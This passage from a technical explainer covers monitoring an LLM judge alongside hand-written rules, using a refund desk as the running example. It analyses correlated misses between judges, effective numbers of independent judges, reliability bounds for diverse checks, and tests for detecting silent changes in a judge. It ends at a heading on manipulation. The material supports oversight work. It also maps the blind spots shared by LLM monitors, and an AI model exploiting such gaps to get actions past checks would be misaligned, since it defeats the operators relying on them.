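Both sides do badly on disguised violations, so the number of violations that both miss is 60 instead of 47. If the judge had missed 78 plain violations and 32 disguised ones, that number would have been only about 41, with the same overall miss rates.

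Bishop and colleagues also show how to calculate a worst case when only one side's difficulty is known. In the reactor protection system they were assessing, engineers could estimate how often the hardware failed for each of fewer than 20 types of demand, but they had only an overall failure rate for the software. The method assigns as many software failures as possible to the type of demand on which the hardware is most likely to fail, then to the next most likely, until all the software failures are assigned.

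Suppose the refund company has measured the rule's miss rate on each kind of violation but knows only that the judge misses 110 in total. In the worst case, the judge misses all 105 disguised violations and 5 plain ones. The rule misses 70 of those 105 and a quarter of the 5, so both sides miss the same 71 or so violations. This is the worst case only if misses are independent within each kind. If some disguised violations are much harder to catch than others, the overlap could be larger.

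### Measures of shared error

Researchers who combine classifiers into ensembles measure diversity in several ways, and these measures can move in different directions. For the refund violations, the disagreement rate is 95 / 245, or 39%. The double-fault measure, which is the share of cases that both classifiers get wrong, is 24.5%. The correlation between their errors is 0.21, where 0 means no association and 1 means that they err on exactly the same cases.

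Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term false agreement for the event that two models both accept a false claim. A refund that breaks the policy and gets a pass from both sides is an example. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the rate of false agreement is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

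For the refund desk this gives 0.192 + 0.21 × 0.246, or 24.5%. The formula shows that shared errors can be reduced by making each side more accurate or by making their errors less alike. Accuracy can matter more. Two judges that each miss 10% of violations, with a correlation of 0.5, both miss only 5.5% of violations, whereas the refund desk's figure would be 19.2% even with a correlation of zero.

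The two sides cannot share more errors than the more accurate one makes. The rule misses 105 violations, so both sides miss at most 105. The judge flags 45 of those, so disagreement exposes 43% of the rule's misses but not the 60 that both sides miss.

Both sides wrongly flag the same 10 acceptable refunds, when between two and three would be expected if their errors were independent. That is four times the expected number, yet the correlation between the false alarms is only 0.05. Because these errors are rare, the operator needs the count as well, since the overlap looks alarming from the ratio alone and negligible from the correlation alone.

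### LLMs that make the same mistakes

Adding a second LLM judge is easier than writing more rules, but it adds less independent evidence than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

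With only two verdicts, wrong answers always match, so the relevant figure is how often two judges are wrong on the same case. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two styles of prompt each. The judges had to pick the better of two responses. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

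*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With ten judges, the formula gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise the number above 1 / ρ, or about 4.9.

The stronger models in the experiment shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company.

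The effective number measures independence, not accuracy. By the same formula, the refund rule and its judge have an effective number of 1.65 on violations, higher than that of the three frontier models, although each misses more than 40% of violations. Hossain and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they added five small models to six frontier judges. The effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8, because errors by small and frontier models had a correlation of only 0.07, but a majority vote of the mixed group was right less often than a vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

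Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a still lower figure on a different task, where nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The judges were models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would be right 99.99% of the time.

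Some of those 51 items may be ambiguous, or the human majority may be wrong. But Kohli adjusted for how much the 100 people disagreed on each item, and that disagreement explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall. Human disagreement therefore doesn't account for most of the difficulty the models shared.

Choosing models from different families helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They read each model's judgment with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Pairing models across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With the other type, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The probes produced less false agreement than the models' written answers, but only because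 they were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated.

Judges that differed more radically in design also made the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", which return probabilities over a fixed list of answers and write no text, with three LLM judges that reason before they answer. The LLM judges repeated the wrong answer of one decision model, Jev, in 96% of their verdicts on the 84 rating-task items where Jev made its most confident errors. Independent errors would have given about 50%. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

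The labels account for part of this. Among items that several people had rated, most of Jev's confident errors were on those where the raters disagreed. The decision models may also be less different from the LLMs than their output suggests. The Decider is a fine-tuned version of an LLM, Qwen3.8-27B, and GPT-5.6 Sol generated the labels for part of its training data. Jev's training data are undisclosed. Two judges that learned from the same sources can make correlated errors even if they answer in different ways.

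### Detecting shared errors without labels

Checking whether two LLM judges contradict themselves can sometimes reveal an error they share. Gorbett and colleagues present each model separately with a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim, and the check doesn't require knowing which one is false.

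The rate of false agreement is at least the share of pairs on which both models accept both contradictory claims. Suppose that two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The minimum is then 6%, while the actual rate is 10%. The test cannot detect the other 4 because at least one model rejected the true claim, which made its answers consistent but wrong.

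On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. The contradictions alone established a minimum of between 2% and 11%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled verdicts cannot support a higher minimum without further assumptions. They also warn that a model trained to answer opposite claims consistently will rarely contradict itself, so its minimum will be close to zero however many errors it shares with other models.

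A hand-written rule is the extreme case because it cannot accept two contradictory claims, even when it is wrong. If a program finds that a purchase was 20 days ago, it will always accept "this refund is within 30 days" and reject "this refund is late." The guaranteed minimum for any pair that includes such a rule is therefore zero, so an operator can use the method only to compare LLM judges with each other.

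Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to rank jointly accepted claims by how likely they were to be false. Within a dataset, 31% to 48% of the tenth it ranked highest were false, compared with 5% to 18% of randomly picked claims. The detector worked much less well on new datasets, and it needs labelled examples and access to the models' internal activity, which most companies that rent a model do not have.

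### Do hand-written rules escape?

Yang made the most direct measurement by comparing a rule set with four LLM judges on the 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. Yang divided each correlation between misses by the largest value that the two miss rates allow. The rules' misses were almost uncorrelated with the judges', with a median of 0.002 or 0.018 depending on how Yang counted the cases that a judge referred to a person. Between pairs of judges, the medians were 0.70 and 0.50 respectively. The highest figure for a rule and a judge, 0.13, was well below the lowest for two judges, 0.43.

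This is good evidence that the rules shared fewer errors with the judges than the judges shared with each other, but weaker evidence that the rules and the judges were independent. Yang also calculated odds ratios within each collection of cases. An odds ratio compares the odds that a judge misses an action the rules missed with the odds that it misses one they caught, so a value of 1 means independence. For the rules and judges, the values ranged from 1.7 to 4.0, and none differed significantly from 1. However, Yang's data cannot rule out dependence as large as that in the refund example, which has an odds ratio of 2.4 and 13 extra shared misses a day.

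Ghafouri's clinical experiment shows how specialisation can offset shared difficulty. Of the 416 planted faults, the rules missed 120 and a majority of the judges missed 56. If those misses were independent, both sides would have missed about 16 of the same faults. They actually shared about 13 misses, so the covariance over all the faults was slightly negative, although with so few shared misses the difference could be chance. The judges caught every wrong unit and wrong code, so the shared misses were all misreported values. Within that type, about 12 shared misses would be expected under independence. The overall covariance also depends on the mix of faults. If Ghafouri had planted mostly misreported values, the two sides would have missed a much larger share of the faults together.

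The results for the refund agents in *trajectory-judge* show the opposite. The eight rules missed 100 of the 300 planted faults, and the step-checking judge missed 43. If their misses were independent, they would have shared about 14, but they shared 41. The correlation between their misses was 0.54, about as high as among the frontier judges in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. All 41 shared misses were invented promises, which no rule checked for.

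Adding a good rule raised the correlation between the rules' misses and the judge's. Mohammadi's ninth rule, which requires the full sequence of steps, caught the 50 faults in which the agent had looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy. The judge had already caught those faults, so the number of shared misses stayed at 41. But the rules now missed only 50 faults in total, so the correlation rose to 0.86. An operator who chose rules to minimise correlation would have rejected this one, although it added a second check on those 50 faults and created no new shared errors.

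No study measures the dependence between rules and LLM judges well. These three studies used constructed cases, and the covariance largely depends on how many of each kind the researchers chose to include. A proper measurement would need live cases, including a labelled sample of those that both sides passed, and enough shared misses to distinguish a small correlation from none. Until then, an operator should not multiply the two miss rates to estimate how many violations get through. Rules do have an advantage over a second LLM in Yang's data, but it depends on whether the rules cover the errors that the judge tends to accept.

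### A complex check beside a simple one

Engineers can avoid estimating the covariance when one system in the pair is simple enough that it might be perfect, meaning that no demand would ever make it fail. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain as their example. Either of its two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might be perfect.

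Let *p*A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand. Let *p*B be the probability that the simple channel, B, is not perfect. The argument has three steps.

1. The reactor is in danger only if both channels fail. A perfect channel never fails, so this requires A to fail and B to be imperfect.
2. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail. The argument assumes the worst, which is that it fails every time A does.
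3. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about its design and is the same for every demand. Learning that B is imperfect therefore says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The probability that both channels fail is then at most *p*A × *p*B. The third step does not work for two ordinary channels, because a demand on which B fails is probably difficult, so A is more likely to fail on it too.

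In practice, assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and a single misunderstanding could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for the probability of such a common cause, and assume that in that case the system is certain to fail. The bound becomes

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*A × *p*B.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for *C*, 1 in 1,000 for *p*A and 1 in 100 for *p*B as plausible values for a carefully engineered system. These values give a result of about 2 in 100,000, half of which comes from *C*.

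Evidence of perfection has to cover every possible demand, so it comes mainly from mathematical proof and exhaustive analysis. A single failure in the final testing disproves the claim. A long run without failures supports it less than one might expect, because a program that fails extremely rarely would produce the same run. For this reason, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) relaxes the requirement to "quasi-perfection", a failure rate below some tiny number ε. If *p*B is now the probability that B falls short of this standard, the bound is *p*A × *p*B + ε(1 − *p*B).

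False alarms require a separate claim. A rule that flags every refund never misses a violation, but it also flags every valid refund. Littlewood and Rushby assign B a second probability of imperfection for false alarms and multiply it by the rate at which an imperfect B would raise them. Either channel can shut down the reactor, so having B adds a risk of needless shutdowns. How strong the claim about false alarms has to be depends on what an alarm triggers. At a refund desk that only logs the rule's verdict, a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time. If the rule overrides the judge, a false alarm denies a customer a valid refund.

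A perfect program can still raise a harmful alarm if its designers chose the wrong thing to check. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, as its designers had specified, and the pilots' displays went blank while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby therefore restrict the claim of perfection to the property that a monitor checks. That property matches the danger in some cases and not in others, so assessors have to estimate how reliably it does.

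### Which rules could meet the conditions

The refund rule does not qualify as a check for violations in general, because it misses 105 of them every day and is therefore certainly imperfect. That makes *p*B equal to 1, so the bound is just the judge's own miss rate of 45%.

A narrower claim is more promising. Suppose the rule only has to catch refunds requested more than 30 days after the recorded purchase date. A programmer can test every interval from zero days to several years, along with leap days, time zones and missing dates. If the company then estimates a 1% chance that a fault remains, and the judge misses 45% of late refunds, the probability that both miss a given late refund is at most 0.45%.

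The company is 99% confident that no late refunds will get through and leaves a 1% chance that as many as 45% might, so this does not mean that about one in 220 will. The calculation also understates the effect of a common cause of error. The rule and the judge may both rely on a purchase date that the payment system recorded wrongly. If the company puts the chance of a systematic fault like that at 2%, the bound rises to about 2.4%, most of it from the shared record. Testing the rule further would hardly help, but checking the dates against a second source might.

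The best candidates are rules that compare recorded values with a limit stated in the policy, such as whether a refund equals the authorised amount or whether the order belongs to the verified customer. Rules that combine a few yes-or-no conditions can also qualify. The spacecraft law in Simpson and colleagues' tests has four conditions, so a programmer can check all 16 combinations against the text of the law. The rule still needs correct values for its conditions, and "the mission is orbital" is easier to record reliably than "the customer was treated unfairly".

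Short code can still be wrong, as the many faulty self-checks in the 1990 experiment showed. A rule with a clean test record may also still miss errors. Ghafouri's rules caught all 60 planted wrong-patient errors, but a rule that misses one such error in a hundred would have a better than even chance of catching all 60.

Many useful rules cannot meet the conditions. A rule that warns when a program drops 30% of the rows in a table is an approximation, because some faulty programs will drop fewer. A word list cannot cover every way of phrasing a bad answer. A rule that takes a model's output as its input can be no more reliable than that output. Mohammadi's ninth rule might be perfect at catching skipped steps, but it also flagged many live runs that were arguably fine, so it would fail because of its false alarms.

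Even the 30-day rule can repeat the error of Flight 903. The policy may have been meant to give customers 30 days with the product. If a parcel arrives a week late and the customer asks for a refund 36 days after the purchase, the rule will count the days correctly but flag a refund that the company would want to pay.

These narrow rules could almost eliminate shared misses for the violations they cover. They don't help with a false claim of damage or an invented promise, for which there may be no record to check. As a company adds such rules, the violations both sides still miss will increasingly be ones that no rule covers and that are plausible enough to pass the model's review.

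## Telling a changed model from changed inputs or outdated rules

If the disagreement rate at the refund desk rises from 4% to 7% in a month, as in the earlier example of drift, the log records 300 more disagreements a day. Chance might account for a few dozen of them, but the rate doesn't show whether the cause of the rest lies in the model, the refunds, the company's policy or the data.

### Four possible causes

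A change in the model is an obvious possible cause, because a company that rents a model has little control over it. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), a deployed model can change through further training, a new system prompt, or quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory. Providers don't always announce such changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints (the addresses software sends requests to) from seven providers. The researchers had no list of true changes to check against, but they counted only jumps of at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's running average. When they asked the providers, Nebius AI replied that it makes changes regularly.

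Faults in the software around a model can have the same effect. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite three bugs that Anthropic documented in 2025. The bugs degraded Claude Sonnet 4 and included routing errors on up to 16% of requests. In the researchers' own small test, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next. They suspected a silent change in infrastructure, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so random sampling could also explain the difference.

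The refunds or the policy may have changed instead. Customers may also be wording their messages differently, sometimes to sway the judge. Or the data feed may contain errors, for example if an update to the payment system swaps the day and month in some purchase dates.

The term "judge drift" can hide these differences. *PromptOps* (2026) uses it to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with people because the cases or the policy have changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses it for a change in the judge itself.

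### Four series that narrow the search

An operator can rule out some causes by plotting four series: the rule's flag rate, the judge's flag rate, their disagreement rate on live refunds, and their disagreement rate on an anchor set. An anchor set is a fixed collection of cases with settled human labels, each saved exactly as the rule and the judge first received it. The company runs both on the saved cases at intervals.

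| What changed | Rule's flag rate | Judge's flag rate | Live disagreement | Anchor disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model or its prompt | Steady | Usually moves | Usually moves | Usually moves |
| The kinds of refund customers request | Usually moves | Usually moves | Usually moves | Steady |
| Only the wording of customers' messages | Steady | May move | May move | Steady |
| The data feed | Usually moves | Moves if the judge uses the same field | Usually moves | Steady |
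| The rule's code | Usually moves | Steady | Usually moves | Usually moves |
| The policy, with no edit to the rule or prompt | Steady at first | Steady at first | Steady at first | Steady |

New customers and faulty data feeds can't affect the saved copies, and an unedited rule always returns the same verdicts on them. If anchor disagreement moves by more than the judge's usual random variation, either the judge or the rule's code has changed. The version fields in the log should show whether anyone edited the rule or the prompt.

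The rule's flag rate gives similar evidence about live data, because an unedited rule can only start flagging more refunds if the data it reads have changed. Suppose the supplier installs a stricter model that flags 300 more acceptable refunds a day, all of which the rule passes. Disagreement rises to 7% and the judge's flag rate rises from 2.5% to 5.5%, but the rule's stays at 3.5%. If swapped dates instead cause the rule to flag 300 more refunds that the judge passes, disagreement also rises to 7%, but the rule's flag rate rises to 6.5% and the judge's stays at 2.5%.

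The four series can't separate a broken feed from a real change in what customers request, because neither affects the anchor set. The operator has to look at the flagged refunds. Swapping the day and month gives a valid date only if the day is 12 or lower, so if nearly all the extra flags have purchase dates early in the month, the feed is probably the cause. The table also covers only one cause at a time, but two can coincide, as when a supplier updates a model during the holiday season.

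### When the total stays at 4%

The disagreement rate can also stay steady when something has changed. The table below compares the ordinary day with two other days that have the same rate.

| Verdicts | Ordinary day | Flags swap sizes | Stricter judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both flag | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Rule-only flag | 250 | 150 | 200 |
| Model-only flag | 150 | 250 | 200 |
| Both pass | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,450 |
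| All flags by the rule | 350 | 250 | 350 |
| All flags by the judge | 250 | 350 | 350 |
| Disagreement rate | 4% | 4% | 4% |

In the middle column, rule-only flags fall from 250 to 150 and model-only flags rise from 150 to 250. Kappa doesn't detect this either, because it stays at 0.31. The two flag rates do. If *r* is the rule's flag rate, *m* the judge's and *d* the disagreement rate, then

rule-only share = (*d* + *r* − *m*) / 2, and model-only share = (*d* − *r* + *m*) / 2.

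On the ordinary day, these give (4 + 3.5 − 2.5) / 2 = 2.5% and (4 − 3.5 + 2.5) / 2 = 1.5%. After the swap, they give 1.5% and 2.5%. An operator who plots only *d* can't see this change.

A new model alone could not have caused the swap. The unedited rule flagged 100 fewer refunds, so its input data must have changed, perhaps because faster deliveries led to fewer late requests. The judge may have changed too, and the anchor set would help show whether it did. In the last column, a stricter judge flags 100 more refunds, half of which the rule also flags. This resolves 50 disagreements and creates 50 new ones, so the number of disagreements stays the same. The rule's total also stays at 350, as it should if only the judge has changed.

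### When the policy changes

An unedited rule is a good point of comparison only while the policy behind it stays the same. Suppose 120 of the rule's 350 daily flags are for requests made 31 to 45 days after purchase, and the judge flags 40 of those 120. The company then extends the refund window to 45 days and updates the judge's prompt but not the rule. The judge now passes all 120, so rule-only flags rise from 250 to 290. Over the following weeks, customers begin to use the extra time, and 260 requests a day that would have come within the first 30 days now come between days 31 and 45. The rule flags them all and the judge passes them, which brings rule-only flags to 550 and the disagreement rate to 7%.

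Of the 550 rule-only flags, 380 are for requests that are no longer late. An operator who treats the rule as the reference would mistake these for late refunds that the judge missed. The anchor set doesn't prevent this mistake, because the new prompt also changes the judge's verdicts on old cases, just as a new model might. The prompt's version number is a better clue to what changed.

If the company also forgets to update the prompt, the log may show no sign of the problem. The rule and the judge both keep flagging the 40 refunds a day that the company now wants to pay, and the log records 40 agreements. To catch this, somebody has to keep a dated list of policy changes and check which rules, prompts and anchor labels each one affects. In this example, any anchor case with a request between day 31 and day 45 needs a new label.

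### How large an anchor set has to be

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much judges change between versions. Twelve models, including five pairs of older and newer versions, scored 977 Brazilian exam essays. The newer version was harsher in three pairs and more lenient in two, by 19 to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change took about 100 essays.

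Sunkavalli also tried monitoring each judge's agreement with human scores. With 20 essays, this detected the 133-point change only 77% of the time, and it didn't show the change's direction or size. A disagreement rate has the same weakness, which is another reason to plot the flag rates.

A flag or a pass carries less information than a score out of 1,000, so the refund company would need more cases. The stricter judge in the table above flags 100 more refunds a day, but it may have changed its verdict on as few as 1% of all refunds. If the company picked 100 anchor cases at random, there would be a 37% chance that none of their verdicts changed. Including more violations and borderline cases makes a change easier to detect. But verdicts also vary by chance. If this judge repeats itself 98.2% of the time, as Im's did, about 4 verdicts in 200 will change without any update. Running the unchanged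 judge twice on the same cases shows how much variation to expect.

Some detectors use borderline inputs for a similar reason. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes one called B3IT, which finds prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between possible next words, so that a small change to the model can change the answer. B3IT may need new prompts after each change, whereas the paper's own system uses the same prompts for every model. Both can show that a model has changed, but labelled refunds are still needed to tell whether it now judges refunds better or worse.

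Operators should compare anchor verdicts case by case as well as in total, because a new version can flag the same number of cases but different ones. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three kinds of change. They recommend recalibrating the scores if the new judge is harsher or more lenient overall, scoring the cases again if it ranks them in a different order, and not deploying it if it no longer tells them apart.

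In the most striking example, Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal, so a reviewer who skimmed the explanations might have missed the problem. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation, and the model didn't have this problem with code reviews. The fault depended on the task and the prompt, so an operator has to test a judge on the company's own cases.

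Zhang and Yang also found that an anchor set can misstate the size of a change. The newer Gemma model was 0.30 standard deviations harsher on the anchors but only 0.11 harsher on a wider pool, and the 0.11 could have been chance. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the anchors understated the change. The two versions fell on opposite sides of the cut-off for 12.5% of the anchors and 33% of the pool. An anchor set is therefore better for detecting a change than for predicting how many live verdicts the change will affect.

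### A test that allows constant checking

A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm each time the operator runs it. Over 20 separate weeks of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Monitoring never stops, so an ordinary test will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing has changed.

Li solves this with a betting test. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the judge has changed. Each time the judge re-scores an anchor case, the monitor calculates

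*g* = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

and multiplies its wealth by

*e* = 1 + λ(*q* − *g*).

Here *q* is the average of *g* over the whole anchor set before monitoring starts, and λ is the size of the bet. This version is a bet that scores have fallen, and a second one with the opposite sign is a bet that they have risen. Li adjusts λ as results come in, but always before the next score arrives.

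At the refund desk, a flag can count as 1 and a pass as 0, so *g* is 0 for a miss, 0.5 for a correct verdict and 1 for a false alarm. Suppose half of the 200 anchor cases are violations, and the judge misses 45 of them and raises 5 false alarms. That gives *q* = 0.4. If λ is 1, a miss multiplies the wealth by 1.4, a correct verdict by 0.9 and a false alarm by 0.4. The average multiplier is

(45 × 1.4 + 150 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.4) / 200 = 1.

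While the judge stays the same, the bet is fair, so the wealth neither grows nor shrinks on average. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 then implies that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs and however often somebody checks it. With one bet in each direction, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

If a new version misses 65 of the violations instead of 45, the average multiplier rises to 1.05. The wealth will then typically reach 20 after about 170 anchor cases. A company that re-judges one anchor case for every 50 live refunds would reach that point in about a day and would make 2% more calls to the judge.

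### Deciding whether the system or the judge changed

Li designed the test for a company that uses an LLM judge to monitor another LLM product. A cheap judge scores every item, a stronger judge scores a sample, and a main test raises an alarm if measured quality falls. It could fall because the product has become worse or because the stronger judge has become harsher.

The attribution rule compares the times of two alarms. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the main test, or within a waiting period of *W* items after it, the verdict is that the judge changed. If the main test raises an alarm and the anchor test doesn't raise one by the end of the waiting period, the verdict is that the product changed. The reasoning is that a changed judge affects both tests, but a worse product can't affect the anchor cases.

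Li tried this on two collections with human ratings, HelpSteer2 (answers by AI assistants) and TL;DR (summaries). Each run had 1,200 items, and any change came after the first 300. After every five items, the judge re-scored one of 200 anchor cases. One change switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the other kept the model but used a stricter prompt. In the rolling test in the last row, a common practice in industry, the monitor repeats a 5% test on recent anchor scores after every new score.

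| Result | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---:|---:|
| New version detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Stricter prompt attributed to the judge, *W* = 300 | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |
| False alarms by the betting test, no change | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms by the rolling test, no change | 75% | 67% |

Li's comparison of methods lists 97% for the same change rather than 60 out of 60, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change. The change was not attributed to the product in any of the 60 runs, but there was little chance of that error because the new version gave higher scores and the main test responds only to lower ones.

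The stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered the scores and could set off the main alarm. With a waiting period of 50 items, the rule wrongly identified the product as the cause in 29 of the 120 HelpSteer2 runs. Extending the period to 300 items reduced these errors to 10 without increasing false alarms, but verdicts took longer. In half of the 120 runs the product had also become worse. Li still counts "judge" as the right answer in those runs, because the main test can't be trusted while the judge's scores are off. The operator therefore still has to check the product after a "judge" verdict.

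The anchor test also has to detect a change faster than the main test does. With 50 anchor cases and one re-scoring every 20 items, the anchor test detected the new version in only 4 of 60 runs on either collection. When Li simulated a harsher judge with the same small anchor set, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs.

### What carries over to hand-written rules

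Li's experiments compare LLM judges with human labels and include no hand-written rules. The anchor test can be used unchanged in a system that has rules, since it needs only the judge and the labelled cases. It would also work with the rule's saved verdicts instead of human labels, because any fixed reference can be used to detect a change in the judge, but only human labels can be used to tell whether the new judge is better.

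If a deterministic rule returns a different verdict on a single saved case, someone has changed its code or the software it runs on, so detecting the change doesn't require a betting test.

For the main test, the refund company could bet that the live disagreement rate has risen above 4%. If this test raised an alarm and the anchors did not, that would suggest the judge had not changed. The alarm would be harder to interpret than in Li's setting, though, because the cause could be different refunds, a broken feed or an edited rule. The operator would still need the rule's flag rate and the version log to tell these apart. The test could also raise an alarm every December because customers return more gifts, which is a real change but not necessarily a harmful one.

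Li's detection rates and delays do not apply to the refund judge, because Li's judges gave graded scores on four or five qualities, while the refund judge gives a single flag or pass. Li's anchor test also pools all topics, so it would be slow to detect a judge that had changed only on, say, refunds for electronics. A company could run a separate test for each department, but each test would need its own anchor cases and a higher threshold.

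### Earlier tests that used disagreement between trained models

Before LLM judges were common, researchers used disagreement between trained models to find out whether new inputs were harming a classifier. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compared hundreds of neural networks on familiar and changed images. On many image collections, plotting accuracy on the changed images against accuracy on the familiar ones gave a straight line, after a standard transformation of both. Agreement between pairs of networks followed almost the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a user can fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate accuracy on the changed images from accuracy on the familiar ones.

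On one set of newly collected photographs, the agreement line predicts that a network with 95% accuracy on the old images will be right on 88.6% of the new ones, while the line fitted to true accuracy gives 87.9%. The method was less accurate on tumour images and wildlife photographs, where neither agreement nor accuracy followed a line closely, but a user could have taken the poor fit for agreement as a warning. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) later applied the method to large pretrained models. But Baek and colleagues found that the two lines matched only for neural networks, not for other classifiers such as random forests, so there is little reason to expect them to match when an LLM is compared with a hand-written rule.

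*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents Detectron, a test that deliberately creates disagreement. It trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed model on old data and to disagree with it as much as possible on a small batch of new data. Agreement on one old case counts for more than disagreement on the entire new batch. If the new cases resemble the old ones, the classifiers can't do both, and they mostly agree with the deployed model. If they disagree with it much more than they do on held-out old data, the new cases probably lie outside what the deployed model learned. With a 5% false alarm rate, Detectron detected a change of hospital in tumour images 97% of the time from 10 images. For heart disease records, it needed 50 cases to reach 82%.

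*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) uses a similar idea to estimate an upper limit on a model's error rate. Disagreement discrepancy is how much more often two classifiers disagree on new data than on old data. The method searches for a "critic", a classifier whose discrepancy with the deployed model is as large as possible. Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of old cases, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of old cases and 15% of new ones. The discrepancy is 12 points, so the model's error on new cases should be at most 17%. This holds if the model's disagreement with the true answers doesn't rise by more than its disagreement with the critic.

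The refund desk's rise from 4% to 7% is a discrepancy of 3 points, but it gives no such limit, because nobody chose the refund rule to be the worst possible critic of the judge.

Detectron and the error bound share a flaw. A training algorithm can't directly maximise a count of disagreements, so both methods use smoother substitutes. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that maximising these substitutes can fail to maximise the real disagreement, even with unlimited data. If the search misses the worst critic, the resulting error limit may be too low. Maximising their own substitute, which avoids the problem in theory, gave a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested.

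Detectron also needs the original training data every time it runs, and it can't easily separate harmful changes from harmless ones. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a method called D3M. D3M draws many variants of the model's last layer, finds the one that disagrees most with the deployed model, and compares that disagreement with its usual range. It raised few alarms on hospital records from 2018 onwards, where the model's accuracy barely changed. It did raise alarms when a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 was applied to older patients.

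D3M's results varied a lot between runs. On 50 heart disease records, it detected the change 69% of the time, compared with 82% for Detectron. Even this comparison may favor D3M, because its false alarm rate was up to 10%, while the Detectron figures match those Ginsberg and colleagues published for a 5% false alarm rate.

A refund company couldn't use any of these methods on its own rule and LLM judge, because it can't retrain a hand-written rule to disagree and usually can't retrain or modify a rented LLM. Newer tests that monitor the inputs directly are a better fit. *WATCH* (2025) uses betting to detect extreme changes in the inputs or a change in how inputs relate to the right answers. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) addresses changes that come after a long stable period. In the approach it builds on, the monitor reduces each input to a single number, ranks it among all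 earlier ones, and bets that the ranks are no longer random. The company could do this with the number of days between purchase and refund request to get an early warning if customers started to return things later. The test would not show whether the change had made the rule, the judge or neither less accurate.

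## Disagreement as a sign of manipulation

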